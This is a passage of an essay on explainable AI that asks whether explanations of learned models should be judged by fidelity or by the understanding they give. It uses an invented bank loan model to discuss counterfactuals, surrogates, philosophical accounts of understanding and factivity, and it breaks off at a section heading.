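# Understanding as a criterion for evaluating explanations of learned models

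## What does it mean to judge an explanation by the understanding it gives?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Much of it concerns learned models, which are systems that get their rule for turning inputs into outputs from training on data rather than from a programmer. To predict which applicants will repay a loan, for example, a bank can ask an expert to write a rule, or it can train a model on the records of past borrowers, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs match what those borrowers did. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* that banks now use such models at scale to predict credit risk. The law still requires a bank that turns a customer down to give a clear and understandable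 reason.

Researchers have many methods for explaining learned models, but they disagree about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. One common standard is fidelity (also called faithfulness or correctness), which is how closely the explanation matches what the model does or computes. A rival standard is whether the people who receive the explanation come to understand the model.

### Why a model can be readable and still opaque

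Computer scientists call a system a black box when an observer can study it only through its inputs and outputs. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, adopt the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between two sources of this opacity. The first is secrecy, when a firm keeps private a model that its own engineers may understand well. Publishing the model would remove this opacity but not the second kind, which comes from complexity. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives according to a set of weights, and a large network has millions of weights or more. Anyone with the file can read them all, but a single weight rarely stands for anything a person would recognise, such as income or debt, and its effect depends on the values of the others. The philosopher Andrés Páez (2019) argues in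 *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a person could examine the training data, the network's structure and all its weights and still not understand why it reached a particular decision.

Models other than neural networks can also be opaque. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. Almost anyone can follow a tree with five questions, but nobody can hold several thousand in mind, even if each one is simple. Sokol and Flach therefore treat opacity as a matter of degree that varies with the reader's background knowledge as well as with the model.

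Suppose a bank trains a network on its past loans, and the network approves applicants who either have an income of at least 40,000 and debt of at most 10,000, or have lived ten years at one address. It refuses everyone else. Ten per cent of applicants have lived ten years at one address. Forty per cent meet the income and debt conditions, and this share is the same among applicants with and without the ten years. The bank would want an explanation of a real network because nobody would have its rule in such a simple form. In this invented case we know the rule, so we can check any explanation against it.

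### Explaining one output, explaining the whole model

XAI researchers use "explanation" broadly, to mean any text, picture, rule or simpler model given to a person to make a model or one of its outputs understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, such as a bank's rejection of a particular loan application, from global ones, which show the patterns in a model's behaviour as a whole. They expect global explanations to matter more to someone looking for bias.

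Suppose a model refuses an applicant with an income of 35,000, debt of 5,000 and six years at her present address. A feature attribution would explain the refusal by giving each part of her application a score for how much it contributed. Her income might get a large score and her debt a small one. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in the formula are the scores. For images, the scores usually take the form of a saliency map, which highlights the regions that influenced the output.

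Attributions can be very revealing. Longo and colleagues mention an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark common in horse pictures. The fault is obvious when the attribution map highlights the watermark and not the horse. The map helps less in another of their examples, where a classifier labels a photograph of a twenty-year-old "young adult" and the map highlights the teeth. The cue could be that the teeth are white or that the person is smiling. The map shows only where the relevant information is, so the viewer has to interpret it.

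A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. The bank might tell the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 40,000. She would also have got it with four more years at the same address. If the bank tells her only about income, she learns one way to succeed next time but doesn't learn that the model also uses time at an address.

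The usual way to explain a model as a whole is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the learned one and that people can follow. Engineers first train the opaque model, then use its behaviour to construct, for example, a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Páez, who calls such devices interpretative models, wants them to be as faithful to the original as possible, with their limits fully disclosed, and adds that fidelity has to be balanced against comprehensibility for the intended user. In the loan case, suppose the surrogate keeps only the income-and-debt rule. A loan officer could apply this one-line rule without a computer, but it would refuse the applicant with a low income and ten years at one address, whom the model approves.

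### Three ways of evaluating an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that the field largely relied on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it" to answer questions such as whether a surrogate is good. They proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and what they have to do.

Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term "application-grounded evaluation" for studies in which people with the relevant expertise do the real job, or part of it, using the explanation. Doctors make diagnoses. In the loan case, officers or lawyers would review actual refusals, and the experimenter would count the errors or instances of discrimination they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by people help others do the same task. These studies are slow and need scarce participants, but they test the system directly on its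 intended use.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simplified version of the real task. Lay participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change to an input would alter it. Researchers can recruit many more lay participants than experts for the same money, and can control conditions that a bank or hospital would not let them change. This method suits general questions, such as which forms of explanation people understand best when they have little time. Its drawback is that the simplified task differs from the real one.

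Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as the number of features it mentions or the depth of a tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow this for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical, but they think it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model. Giving a shallow tree a good score, for example, assumes that people can follow shallow trees, and if nobody has checked whether they can, the score measures only depth.

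Few researchers seem to have checked whether their explanations help people understand. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 253 that used terms suggesting evaluation with people. On reading these, they found that only 128, or 0.7 per cent of all the papers, had run a human study. That figure is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and would miss a study that an abstract did not describe in the expected words. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 per cent, but they also cite a hand-read sample with a much higher share. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta and colleagues (2022) reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in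 five reported an evaluation with users. The two counts cover different bodies of work, so one should not average them. On either count, most papers that propose an explanation method do not test it with the people it is meant for. Even among the 128 human studies, thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

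### Fidelity belongs to the explanation, understanding to the person

An engineer can apply these standards even if nobody at the bank can understand the explanation. To measure the fidelity of the loan surrogate, she runs the surrogate and the model on the same applicants and counts how often they agree. To check a feature attribution, she can delete the parts of the input with the highest scores and see whether the output changes as expected from the scores. She can also scramble the model's internal numbers and produce the explanation again. If it comes out the same, it cannot have depended on anything the model had learned. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying data recorded over time, relies on checks like these.

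Understanding is a state of a person, so it varies between people even when the explanation is the same. A complete printout of the network's weights matches the model perfectly, but a loan officer would learn nothing from it. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) makes the general point that an accurate account of how a model produced its output may remain incomprehensible to people without technical knowledge. The one-line surrogate departs from the model, but everyone can follow it. It is harder to say whether a person who follows it understands *the model*, because she may have understood only the surrogate.

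In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) measure the "goodness" of an explanation separately from what users come to know about the system, which they call the user's mental model. Independent researchers rate goodness against a checklist, with no user present. Hoffman and colleagues write that being an explanation is "not a property of statements, it is an interaction", because what counts as one depends on what the user already knows and wants to find out. Suh and colleagues compare giving an explanation to sending a signal, which is no evidence that anybody received it.

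Fidelity still matters to someone who cares about understanding. Sokol and Flach warn that methods which explain an existing black box from outside can produce explanations that misdescribe it. A reader who accepts such an explanation gets a false picture of the model, though it may be a very clear one. The dispute is over whether a high fidelity score is enough to make an explanation good, or whether fidelity is only one of the things that help a reader understand.

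### From understanding to fairness and oversight

People usually want an explanation of a loan model so that they can check whether the bank is treating them fairly, supervise the model, repair it or defend its decisions to a regulator. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations give users a good mental model of the system, which in turn lets them trust the system to the right degree and work well with it. They propose their measures to test this hypothesis.

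*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general version. A method provides information, a person engages with it and comes to understand the system better, and that understanding affects whether her goals are met. Context, such as how much is at stake, influences the last two steps. The paper sorts the people concerned into five classes, which in the loan case would be the officer who uses the model, the engineers who developed it, the applicants, the bank that deployed it and the regulator. They differ in what they already know. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes bankers as knowing a lot about the field but little about the technology, and customers as knowing little about either, so an explanation that works for one group may fail the other.

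Langer and colleagues also distinguish between a system having a property, such as fairness, and a person being able to tell whether it does. An auditor who understands the loan model can see that the ten-year clause favours people who have stayed put, and can ask whether that is fair to the young or to recent immigrants. But somebody still has to change the model to make it fairer. Explanations contribute mainly to the auditor's knowledge, and affect fairness only through what she and others then do.

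Langer and colleagues drew 29 goals, including safety, accountability and legal compliance, from more than 100 publications that recommend XAI as a way to reach them. Most of those publications did not test empirically whether XAI helps. Better understanding can also work against a goal. A user who learns where a system fails may trust it less, which is good if the aim is well-placed trust but bad for a firm that only wants acceptance. In an earlier experiment that Langer and colleagues describe, extra information about an automated personnel selection system made it seem more transparent to participants but less acceptable.

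These doubts give a practical reason to measure understanding as well as the final outcome. Suppose the bank introduces explanations and its officers catch no more unfair refusals than before. The officers may not have understood the model, or they may have understood it well but had no authority to overrule it. Researchers who record only the final outcome can't tell which problem occurred, and the two need different remedies.

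Páez argues that understanding should be the goal of XAI as a whole, because the point of explaining a model is to make it understandable to somebody. He observes that researchers have described the aim as transparency, interpretability or trust, and have left each of these underspecified. Without an account of what it is for a person to understand a model, explanatory methods "lack a well-defined theoretical and practical goal", and there is no principled way to say that one of them has succeeded. He does not think trust can serve as that goal, because trust involves a decision to act on an output, and two people with the same grasp of the loan model may decide differently if one of them has more to lose. He adds that a focus on understanding would relax the demand that everything in an explanation be true, which he thinks is impossible to meet for opaque models.

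Páez's proposal also changes whom an explanation has to satisfy. In the sciences, a novice can hope to become an expert and master the best explanation available, but a doctor or parole officer who uses a learned model is not going to become a computer scientist. Páez sees no reason to expect one explanation to serve them all. Sokol and Flach similarly define explainability as whatever leads to understanding in a particular audience, so they favour studies of what that audience has understood over other measures.

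Páez accepts that his proposal depends on an account of what it means to understand a model. Without one, he would only have replaced one vague aim with another, since "understanding" is no more precise a word than "interpretability". He spends much of the paper developing such an account, and he considers whether the applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her and the auditor who wants to know how the model works are looking for the same thing.

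## Is understanding a decision different from understanding the whole model?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can understand why a model rejected one applicant without also understanding something about how the model works in general. If that isn't possible, the many XAI methods that explain a single output have to convey more than they appear to.

### Three forms of understanding

Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, starts from three ordinary sentences: Mary understands that her class starts in an hour, she understands the New York City subway system, and she understands why the coffee spilled. The first describes propositional understanding, which is understanding that something is the case, and it means much the same as saying that she knows when her class starts. The second describes objectual understanding, whose object is a whole subject or system. The third describes understanding-why.

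A loan officer at the bank can have all three kinds of understanding. If he reads "refused" on his screen, he understands that the model refused the applicant. If he also sees what the refusal depended on, he understands why. If he sees how income, debt and years at one address together determine the output for any applicant, he understands the model.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as propositional understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig, in a 2003 discussion that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes as influential, separated understanding that something is so from understanding a subject such as politics or the presidency. According to Grimm, Kvanvig also holds that to understand why the coffee spilled is to understand that it spilled because of, say, a jolt to the table, which would make understanding-why a kind of propositional understanding.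 Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, likewise contrasts just two forms, understanding that can be expressed in a sentence and understanding of a topic. The classification matters because, if understanding why the bank refused the applicant means only understanding that some "because" sentence is true, she should have that understanding as soon as a reliable source tells her the sentence.

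Objectual understanding is harder to pass on in a sentence, because it concerns how things fit together. Páez quotes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who describes understanding as "grasping relations of parts to other parts" and perhaps of parts to a whole. Grimm similarly describes the thing understood as a system or structure whose parts depend on one another. He points out that we might say someone knows a lot about the subway but doesn't really know the subway. Such a person could recite its history and routes without knowing how closing one station would affect trains elsewhere.

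Grimm tries to replace the metaphor of "grasping" with something more definite. A person can grasp a simple machine with her hands by moving a lever and watching what else moves. He suggests that grasping a system mentally means being able to anticipate how a change in one part will lead, or fail to lead, to changes in another. Someone who grasps how the spill depended on the jolt can tell what would have happened with a gentler jolt or none.

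### Knowing why without understanding why

Páez describes a man who has often heard from serious news outlets that greenhouse gases are largely responsible for global warming, but has never thought about how. The man knows why the earth is warming, but he has no idea what would happen to global temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Páez concludes that the man does not understand why the earth is warming, because he cannot answer what-if questions like these.

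Grimm makes the same point with the coffee. If a reliable friend who saw the spill tells you that a knee jolted the table, you know the cause. You might still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee. Grimm admits that most people who were told this could answer. He claims only that someone can know the cause without being able to answer such questions, and that being able to answer them takes extra mental work. The global-warming case is more persuasive, since many people are in that man's position.

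Other philosophers think that understanding why something happened is just knowing its cause or a correct explanation of it. Peter Lipton, whom Grimm quotes, counted understanding-why as knowledge that something is the case, whether about causes or other connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Kareem Khalifa argues that to understand is to know a correct explanation, so good theories of explanation and knowledge would tell us all we need to know about understanding. Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists already use them whenever they test explanations and discard the bad ones. Emily Sullivan adds that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires the ability to notice if it changes.

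Bradford Skow describes someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but doesn't understand why, since he has no idea how acid does this. Grimm replies that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook who knows her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions understands why, even if she knows nothing about the chemistry. Paulina Sliwa agrees that people in such cases understand something, though perhaps not much.

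The onion example counts against Skow's demand for a mechanism, but it does not show that knowing a cause is enough. The cook can also answer what-if questions, since she knows that her eyes will clear if she stops and that carrots would not have made her cry. The man in Páez's example can't answer such questions about greenhouse gases. Understanding can therefore be easy to gain and still require more than knowing a true "because" sentence.

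Grimm himself argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006) that understanding is a kind of knowledge. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014), he defends the traditional view that to understand something is to know its causes, which he traces back at least to Aristotle, provided that the person grasps the causal relationships themselves rather than propositions about them. He therefore disagrees with Lipton about what sort of knowledge understanding is. For anyone evaluating explanations, whether the result counts as knowledge matters less than whether a person who has heard the cause can do anything further with it. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues set the philosophical debate aside in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) because they consider the differences marginal at best.

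*Explicating objectual understanding* proposes treating understanding as a matter of degree, which also helps here. On that account, a person's understanding of a subject increases with, among other things, her ability to use a theory of it. Someone who knows only that greenhouse gases warm the earth could then count as understanding a little, and the disagreement would be about where to set the threshold.

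Kvanvig has a different reason for separating knowledge from understanding. He thinks luck can rule out knowledge without ruling out understanding. In his example, as Grimm fills it in, a joker who has done no research writes a book about why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America, and happens to get everything right. A careful reader does not know why the Comanches dominated, because she is right only by accident, but Kvanvig thinks she still understands why. Duncan Pritchard disagrees, because he doesn't believe that made-up facts can give anyone a real understanding of the world. Grimm points out that we readily say someone knows how to fix a computer even if he learned it by luck, so understanding could tolerate luck and still be a kind of knowledge. A test made of questions will not settle the dispute, because a loan officer who guessed the model's rule would get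 the same score as one who had worked it out.

### From one decision to the model

If understanding-why requires answers to what-if questions, Grimm and Páez think it must be objectual understanding on a small scale. Páez takes over Grimm's argument and applies it to learned models. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. A person who understands why something happened can answer what-if questions about it.
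2. To answer them, she has to grasp how the outcome depends on the things that could have been different.
3. These dependencies form a structure, and grasping how the parts of a structure depend on one another is objectual understanding.
4. Understanding why something happened is therefore objectual understanding of a limited part of a system.
5. The output of a learned model depends on the input through the model. To understand why the model gave an output, a person therefore needs some objectual understanding of the model.

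Grimm supports the middle steps by considering alternatives. If you understand why the cup spilled rather than stayed upright, you see what made the difference. He suggests that you grasp a "mini" structure, a small representation of how the knee, the table and the cup affect one another. Páez uses the climate as an example, since nobody could say how an eruption would affect temperatures without some idea of the structure and chemistry of the atmosphere. He also responds to philosophers who think that understanding-why requires truth in a way that objectual understanding does not, denying that this difference holds for learned models.

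The argument leaves open how much of the system a person has to grasp. The coffee example requires grasping only three objects, while the eruption example requires a fair amount of atmospheric science. A critic could accept the argument and still say that the structure needed to understand one output may be too small to count as understanding the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon reserve objectual understanding for wide subjects with a large network of connected propositions. They contrast this with understanding why an unplugged tumble-dryer isn't working, which is easy. On their usage, the dryer's owner has understanding-why without objectual understanding, even though she knows how the dryer depends on its plug.

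### Can one counterfactual explain a refusal?

The loan model lets us check what a reader can learn from a short explanation. The refused applicant has an income of 35,000, a debt of 5,000 and six years at one address, and the bank has told her that an income of 40,000 would have been enough. The table compares what she could work out from this counterfactual with what she could work out from the one-line surrogate (income of at least 40,000, debt of at most 10,000). It assumes that she relies only on what she has been given.

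| Change to her application | What the model does | With the counterfactual | With the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 40,000 | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Income of 40,000, debt of 12,000 | Refuses | Cannot tell | Refuses |
| No debt | Refuses | Cannot tell | Refuses |
| Ten years at her address | Approves | Cannot tell | Refuses (wrong) |

With the counterfactual alone, she can answer only the question the bank has already answered. By Páez's standard, she does not understand the refusal. Someone who equates understanding with knowing a correct explanation could say she understands it a little, since what the bank told her is true.

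The cook can make more of the explanation about onions than the applicant can of the bank's sentence, because the cook already knows a good deal about onions and eyes. Grimm, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a one-word explanation such as "traffic" can convey to a colleague why you are late if the colleague already has the right concepts. The applicant's background knowledge is about banks in general. She would probably infer, correctly, that an income of 45,000 would also have been enough. But she might also think that paying off her debts would help, when in her case it would make no difference. With an opaque model, people often cannot tell which of their ordinary assumptions still hold.

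Páez gives a technical reason for this difficulty in *Axe the X in XAI*. In a neural network, unlike in a linear formula, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. The same is true of the loan model, where raising an applicant's income from 35,000 to 40,000 changes the output only if her debt is no more than 10,000 and she has spent less than ten years at her address. Her counterfactual is therefore a poor guide for a neighbour with more debt.

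She could fill in the whole table if the bank gave her three more counterfactuals: that ten years at her address would have been enough, that an income of 40,000 would not have been enough with debt above 10,000, and that paying off her debt would not have helped while her income stayed the same. She would then know most of the model's rule, but only because the rule is so short. Suppose the bank also used the model for business loans, with separate conditions. She could answer every question about her own application without knowing those conditions. The example therefore supports a modest version of the conclusion that Grimm and Páez reach. To understand her refusal, she needs to grasp the part of the model that bears on her case, which may be much less than the whole.

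Páez goes further and claims that people need an interpretative model, his term for a surrogate, to understand a decision. The table partly supports this, since the surrogate answers more of the questions than the counterfactual does. But it answers one of them wrongly, and the applicant couldn't notice the error unless the bank told her where the surrogate fails. A few well-chosen counterfactuals would serve her better here. Páez could reply that someone who works out a rule from counterfactuals has built an interpretative model in her head, but then his claim would no longer favour one method of explanation over another.

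### Functional and mechanistic understanding

A person might know exactly which inputs lead to which outputs without knowing what happens in between. Páez describes this situation using a distinction from psychology. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld contrast understanding a thing through its parts and causal processes with understanding it through its functions and goals. Páez gives the example of an alarm clock, which beeps because a circuit has connected the buzzer to a power source, and also because its owner set it to wake her.

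Páez cites psychological research suggesting that people often prefer functional reasoning and find it less demanding, and that they tend to assume things with the same function share other properties. He infers that people who understand a model functionally will easily conclude that similar inputs produce similar outputs. That conclusion can be wrong for the loan model. If two applicants both have low incomes, but one has spent nine years at her address and the other ten, the model refuses one and approves the other.

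Páez thinks that researchers who aim only at functional understanding have partly given up on explaining models. He says they treat the model as an oracle to be trusted without understanding, using methods such as LIME that don't examine the model's computation. He would also think it insufficient to let the applicant change the figures on a web form and see the new result, because she would only be generalising from very few trials. True counterfactual reasoning, in his view, draws on knowledge of how the model works.

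Páez gives several reasons for wanting more. A model may rely on patterns that held in past data but will not hold in future. If a housing shortage left people unable to afford to move, ten years at one address might no longer indicate a reliable borrower, and the bank could not tell this from the model's past accuracy. Páez also worries that designers of functional explanations will tailor them to what users like to hear. And when an unexpected output harms someone, a court cannot decide who is to blame if all it has is the model's past accuracy.

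These are good reasons to want more than a record of accuracy, but they don't show that anyone has to look inside the model. An auditor who knows about the ten-year condition can foresee the trouble with housing and explain to a court why the model approved a particular borrower. She needs to know the rule that links inputs to outputs, not the weights that implement it. Páez's preferred device, a surrogate model, also imitates only the original model's behaviour, so it can match every output and still reveal nothing about the network's internal workings.

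Part of the trouble is that Páez uses "functional" for both the purpose of a model and the pattern of its inputs and outputs. A new employee may know that the loan model is meant to pick out people who will repay, but not know which inputs matter. An outside auditor may have worked out the whole rule without knowing what the bank wants it for. The auditor can answer what-if questions about outputs, so by the standard Páez applies to global warming, she seems to understand the decisions.

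Páez's objection to tinkering is sound when there are few trials. Someone who changes one figure on the form and sees an approval has learned about only one case. But an applicant who has only three figures to vary could discover the full rule with enough trials, and Páez says earlier in the same paper that adjusting an input and observing the effects is a way to begin understanding a system. Nobody can try every combination in a network with hundreds of inputs, and knowing the inner computation may be the only way to find out which combinations matter.

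*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) divides understanding differently. It holds that explanations made after training can give people a weak form of objectual understanding of a model, but not explanatory understanding of it. If that is right, someone can partly understand how a model behaves without being able to say why it behaves that way.

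Páez accepts that not every user needs what he recommends. People who get book or film suggestions from an online service may be content if the suggestions are good, because a bad one does them little harm and learning how the system works would take effort.

### What each kind of understanding implies for a test

A researcher can test whether the applicant understands her refusal by keeping to her application and asking how the output would change if parts of it were different. Some of the questions must be about changes that the explanation did not mention. If the bank has told her about an income of 40,000 and the researcher asks about that same income, a correct answer shows only that she remembers what she read, just as a man can repeat that greenhouse gases warm the earth without understanding why.

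Testing whether a loan officer understands the model requires questions about many applicants, and the result depends on which applicants the researcher chooses. Suppose an officer has learned only the surrogate. He will be wrong about applicants who have lived ten years at one address but fail the income and debt conditions. They make up 6 per cent of all applicants (60 per cent of the 10 per cent who have lived that long at one address), so he would score about 94 per cent on a random sample without knowing one of the two ways to qualify for a loan. To detect this, the researcher has to include enough long-term residents with low incomes.

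Questions can also test different kinds of performance. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish comprehension, which a person can put into words, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints the song "99 bottles". A student with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, and one with deep enabledness can rearrange the program so that it no longer prints "1 bottles". The distinction matters for testing because people may understand more than they can say. Páez, following Lipton, notes that someone who has watched a mechanical model of the solar system might understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards without being able to explain it.

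None of these questions requires the participant to know anything about the inside of the network. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks, aims to provide that knowledge. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that researchers in the field want to know both the prediction and the structures and features that cause it. To test for this kind of understanding, an experimenter could ask the participant which units in the loan network respond to years at one address, or what the network would do with a given applicant if someone switched those units off.

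An officer who predicts every output correctly might fail all such questions and still do his job well, but an engineer who failed them all could not repair the network well. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends stating in advance who needs to understand what, in what scope and depth, and what would count as evidence that they do. Its example for an engineer debugging a system is that she can locate a fault and justify her repair using logs and tests.

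## Must an explanation be true to give understanding?

A loan officer who has learned only the surrogate (income of at least 40,000, debt of at most 10,000) correctly predicts the model's decision for 94 per cent of applicants. He can also tell most of them what would happen if they earned more or owed less. Yet the surrogate misdescribes the model, since it rejects people whom the model approves. Some philosophers would conclude that the officer does not understand the model, or understands only the part that the surrogate gets right. Others think that false representations can give people real understanding. Páez adds that for opaque models there is no alternative to such representations, because nobody can give a true explanation of these models.

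### Strict factivity, moderate factivity and non-factivism

Factivity is the condition that a person's account of something must be true for her to understand it. Strict factivists require the whole account to be true, including the details. Moderate factivists require only the central claims to be true, so a person can be wrong about a detail and still understand. Páez places Jonathan Kvanvig in this group. Non-factivists, such as Catherine Elgin, reject the condition. Elgin calls the models and idealisations of science "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks that scientists could not understand the world without them.

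Duncan Pritchard defends factivity for understanding-why with the example of a burned house. The owner believes vandals set fire to it, but the cause was faulty wiring. Pritchard says the owner clearly does not understand why his house burned down, and it is hard to disagree. But the example doesn't help us choose between strict and moderate factivity, because the owner is wrong about the cause, which is the most central part of the explanation. Suppose the owner correctly blames the wiring but thinks the fire began in the kitchen when it began in the hall. A strict factivist has to say that he doesn't understand why the house burned down. Most people would say that he does, though not perfectly, and moderate factivity allows this.

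Páez answers Pritchard with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is false, strictly speaking, but Páez thinks its falsity can hardly prevent the engineer from understanding the collapse. His other example is an economist who explains a sudden rise in inflation with a model of the economy that cannot be literally true. He concludes that factivity is defensible only in simple cases, where somebody can give a complete analysis of the relevant causes.

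The engineer is a good example against strict factivity, but moderate factivists can accommodate her. The house owner is wrong about the cause, whereas the engineer's conclusion about it, for example that one girder carried too much weight, may be entirely true even though her equations are very slightly inaccurate. At the speeds of traffic and wind, the error in Newton's equations is far too small to measure on a bridge. If she blamed the girder when a corroded bolt had failed, she would be no better off than the house owner, however good her physics. The economist is a harder case for factivists because nobody knows how large the errors in a model of a whole economy are, or which of its conclusions they affect.

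### Why scientists keep false models

An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood that people keep in a representation because it helps them grasp the target. Philosophers often use the ideal gas law as their example:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. The law treats molecules as taking up negligible space and not attracting one another. No real gas is like that, and the law gives wrong answers at high pressure. Fleisher (2022) points out in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that a student who learns the law still seems to gain some understanding of gases.

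Subway maps are a more familiar case. Páez notes that they alter the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels to make the network easy to follow, but they have to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, the London Underground map distorts the network as well as leaving out detail, because it shows straight lines where the real tunnels bend.

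Elgin describes representations like these as "true enough". A model can be true enough because it is approximately true, because it departs from the truth only in irrelevant respects, or because it is false only of cases that nobody cares about. The gas law is approximately true of the air in a balloon. The subway map is wrong about distances, which rarely matter to a passenger working out where to change trains. But the same map is not true enough for somebody deciding whether to walk between two stations, because distances matter to that decision. Elgin accepts that whether a representation is true enough depends on the context.

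Fleisher retells a more extreme example from Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will give regurgitated blood to one that has not. Biologists explain how this sharing could have evolved by modelling it as a repeated game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round a bat does better by keeping its food, but over many rounds it does better by sharing with those that share in return. The model represents the bats as interacting only in pairs, reproducing asexually and belonging to an infinite population. Real populations are finite, and chance affects which traits spread in them, so the model is false about things that make a difference. Potochnik thinks these falsehoods are necessary because, if biologists included every influence on the bats, they could no longer pick out the one that interests them, the long-term benefit of sharing.

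### The falsehood as a means to true beliefs

Factivists reply that a useful falsehood is only a means of reaching true beliefs. On Michael Strevens's account of the gas law, when physicists represent molecules as not interacting, they are telling readers that the interactions make no difference to how pressure varies with volume under ordinary conditions. Readers know that real molecules interact, so they do not take this description literally, and what they learn from it is true.

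Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false part of an idealisation contributes convenience and only the true part contributes understanding. The gas law supports them, because physicists can show that the interactions are irrelevant without pretending that there are none. Statistical mechanics supplies a more accurate equation, which they can extend as far as they like:

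PV/nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

The terms with B and C represent the effects of interactions between molecules. In a thin gas, n/V is small, so these terms almost vanish and the right-hand side comes close to 1, which gives the ideal gas law. Sullivan still thinks physicists are right to keep the idealisation, because it separates what matters from what doesn't more clearly than the longer equation does.

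This reply does not cover the assumption of infinitely many bats, since the size of a population does matter to its evolution. Insa Lawler and Collin Rice offer factivists a different answer. Lawler proposes that people use falsehoods to extract true information, and that only this information belongs to what they understand. Rice argues that a model may distort its target throughout and still lead people to true beliefs about which features matter and what would happen if those features changed. On either view, a biologist learns from the game that sharing can spread because sharers get help in return, without coming to believe that there are infinitely many bats.

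Potochnik could answer that biologists would not have reached this conclusion without the false model. Factivists can agree, because they deny only that the false parts belong to what the biologist understands. The two sides are also closer than their names suggest in how they judge explanations. Elgin wouldn't call the bat model true enough if sharing brought no benefit to real bats. She and the factivists both expect a good idealisation to lead its users to true conclusions about the matter that interests them.

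### Can anyone explain an opaque model truly?

Physicists who idealise a gas have a more accurate equation to fall back on. Páez thinks that people who explain opaque models have nothing of the kind. A true explanation of an output, he argues, would have to describe what produced it, and he gives several reasons why nobody can do this for a neural network:

1. Many networks are partly random.
2. Nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings of the weights would give equally accurate results.
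3. Even someone who could see all the weights would be unable to relate them to the features of the input, because each input passes through many layers of intertwined calculations.

He concludes that understanding-why in machine learning cannot, even in principle, satisfy the factivity condition. Since he also thinks people can understand learned models, he infers that this understanding doesn't require truth.

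The randomness Páez mentions in 2019 occurs while engineers select the data, train the network and evaluate it. Once they have fixed its weights, the loan network gives the same applicant the same answer every time. Páez writes in *Axe the X in XAI* that "the trained model does not behave stochastically". Some systems do use randomness when they run, such as text generators that pick each word at random from a set of likely ones. An engineer can still give a true account of the probabilities and record which word was picked.

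The claim about hidden layers is also wrong as stated. Engineers call a layer hidden when it lies between the input and the output, and anyone who has the model file can read the layer's weights. Outsiders may not have the file, but only because the bank keeps it secret.

Páez supports the claim with the identifiability problem. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its weights, and neural networks usually are not. Suppose the loan network has one internal unit that responds to income and debt and another that responds to years at an address. If an engineer swapped the two units along with their connections, the network's output for every applicant would stay the same, so no amount of data on past borrowers could determine which arrangement is correct. But training produced one of these arrangements, and the bank saved it, so there is no doubt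 about which weights the trained network has. The identifiability problem therefore doesn't support Páez's statement that the true description is "forever inaccessible to human subjects". It would matter to a journalist who could only submit applications and watch the results.

Relating weights to features is difficult, and Páez is right that a reader can't tell from a list of weights what changing one input will do. But true statements about this can still be made. For the loan model, one sentence can state when a higher income changes the decision, even though that depends on debt and years at an address. For a network with hundreds of inputs, a similar sentence might be far too long to read, or nobody might know how to find it. These limits are practical and vary from one model to another.

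### The dispute with Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher

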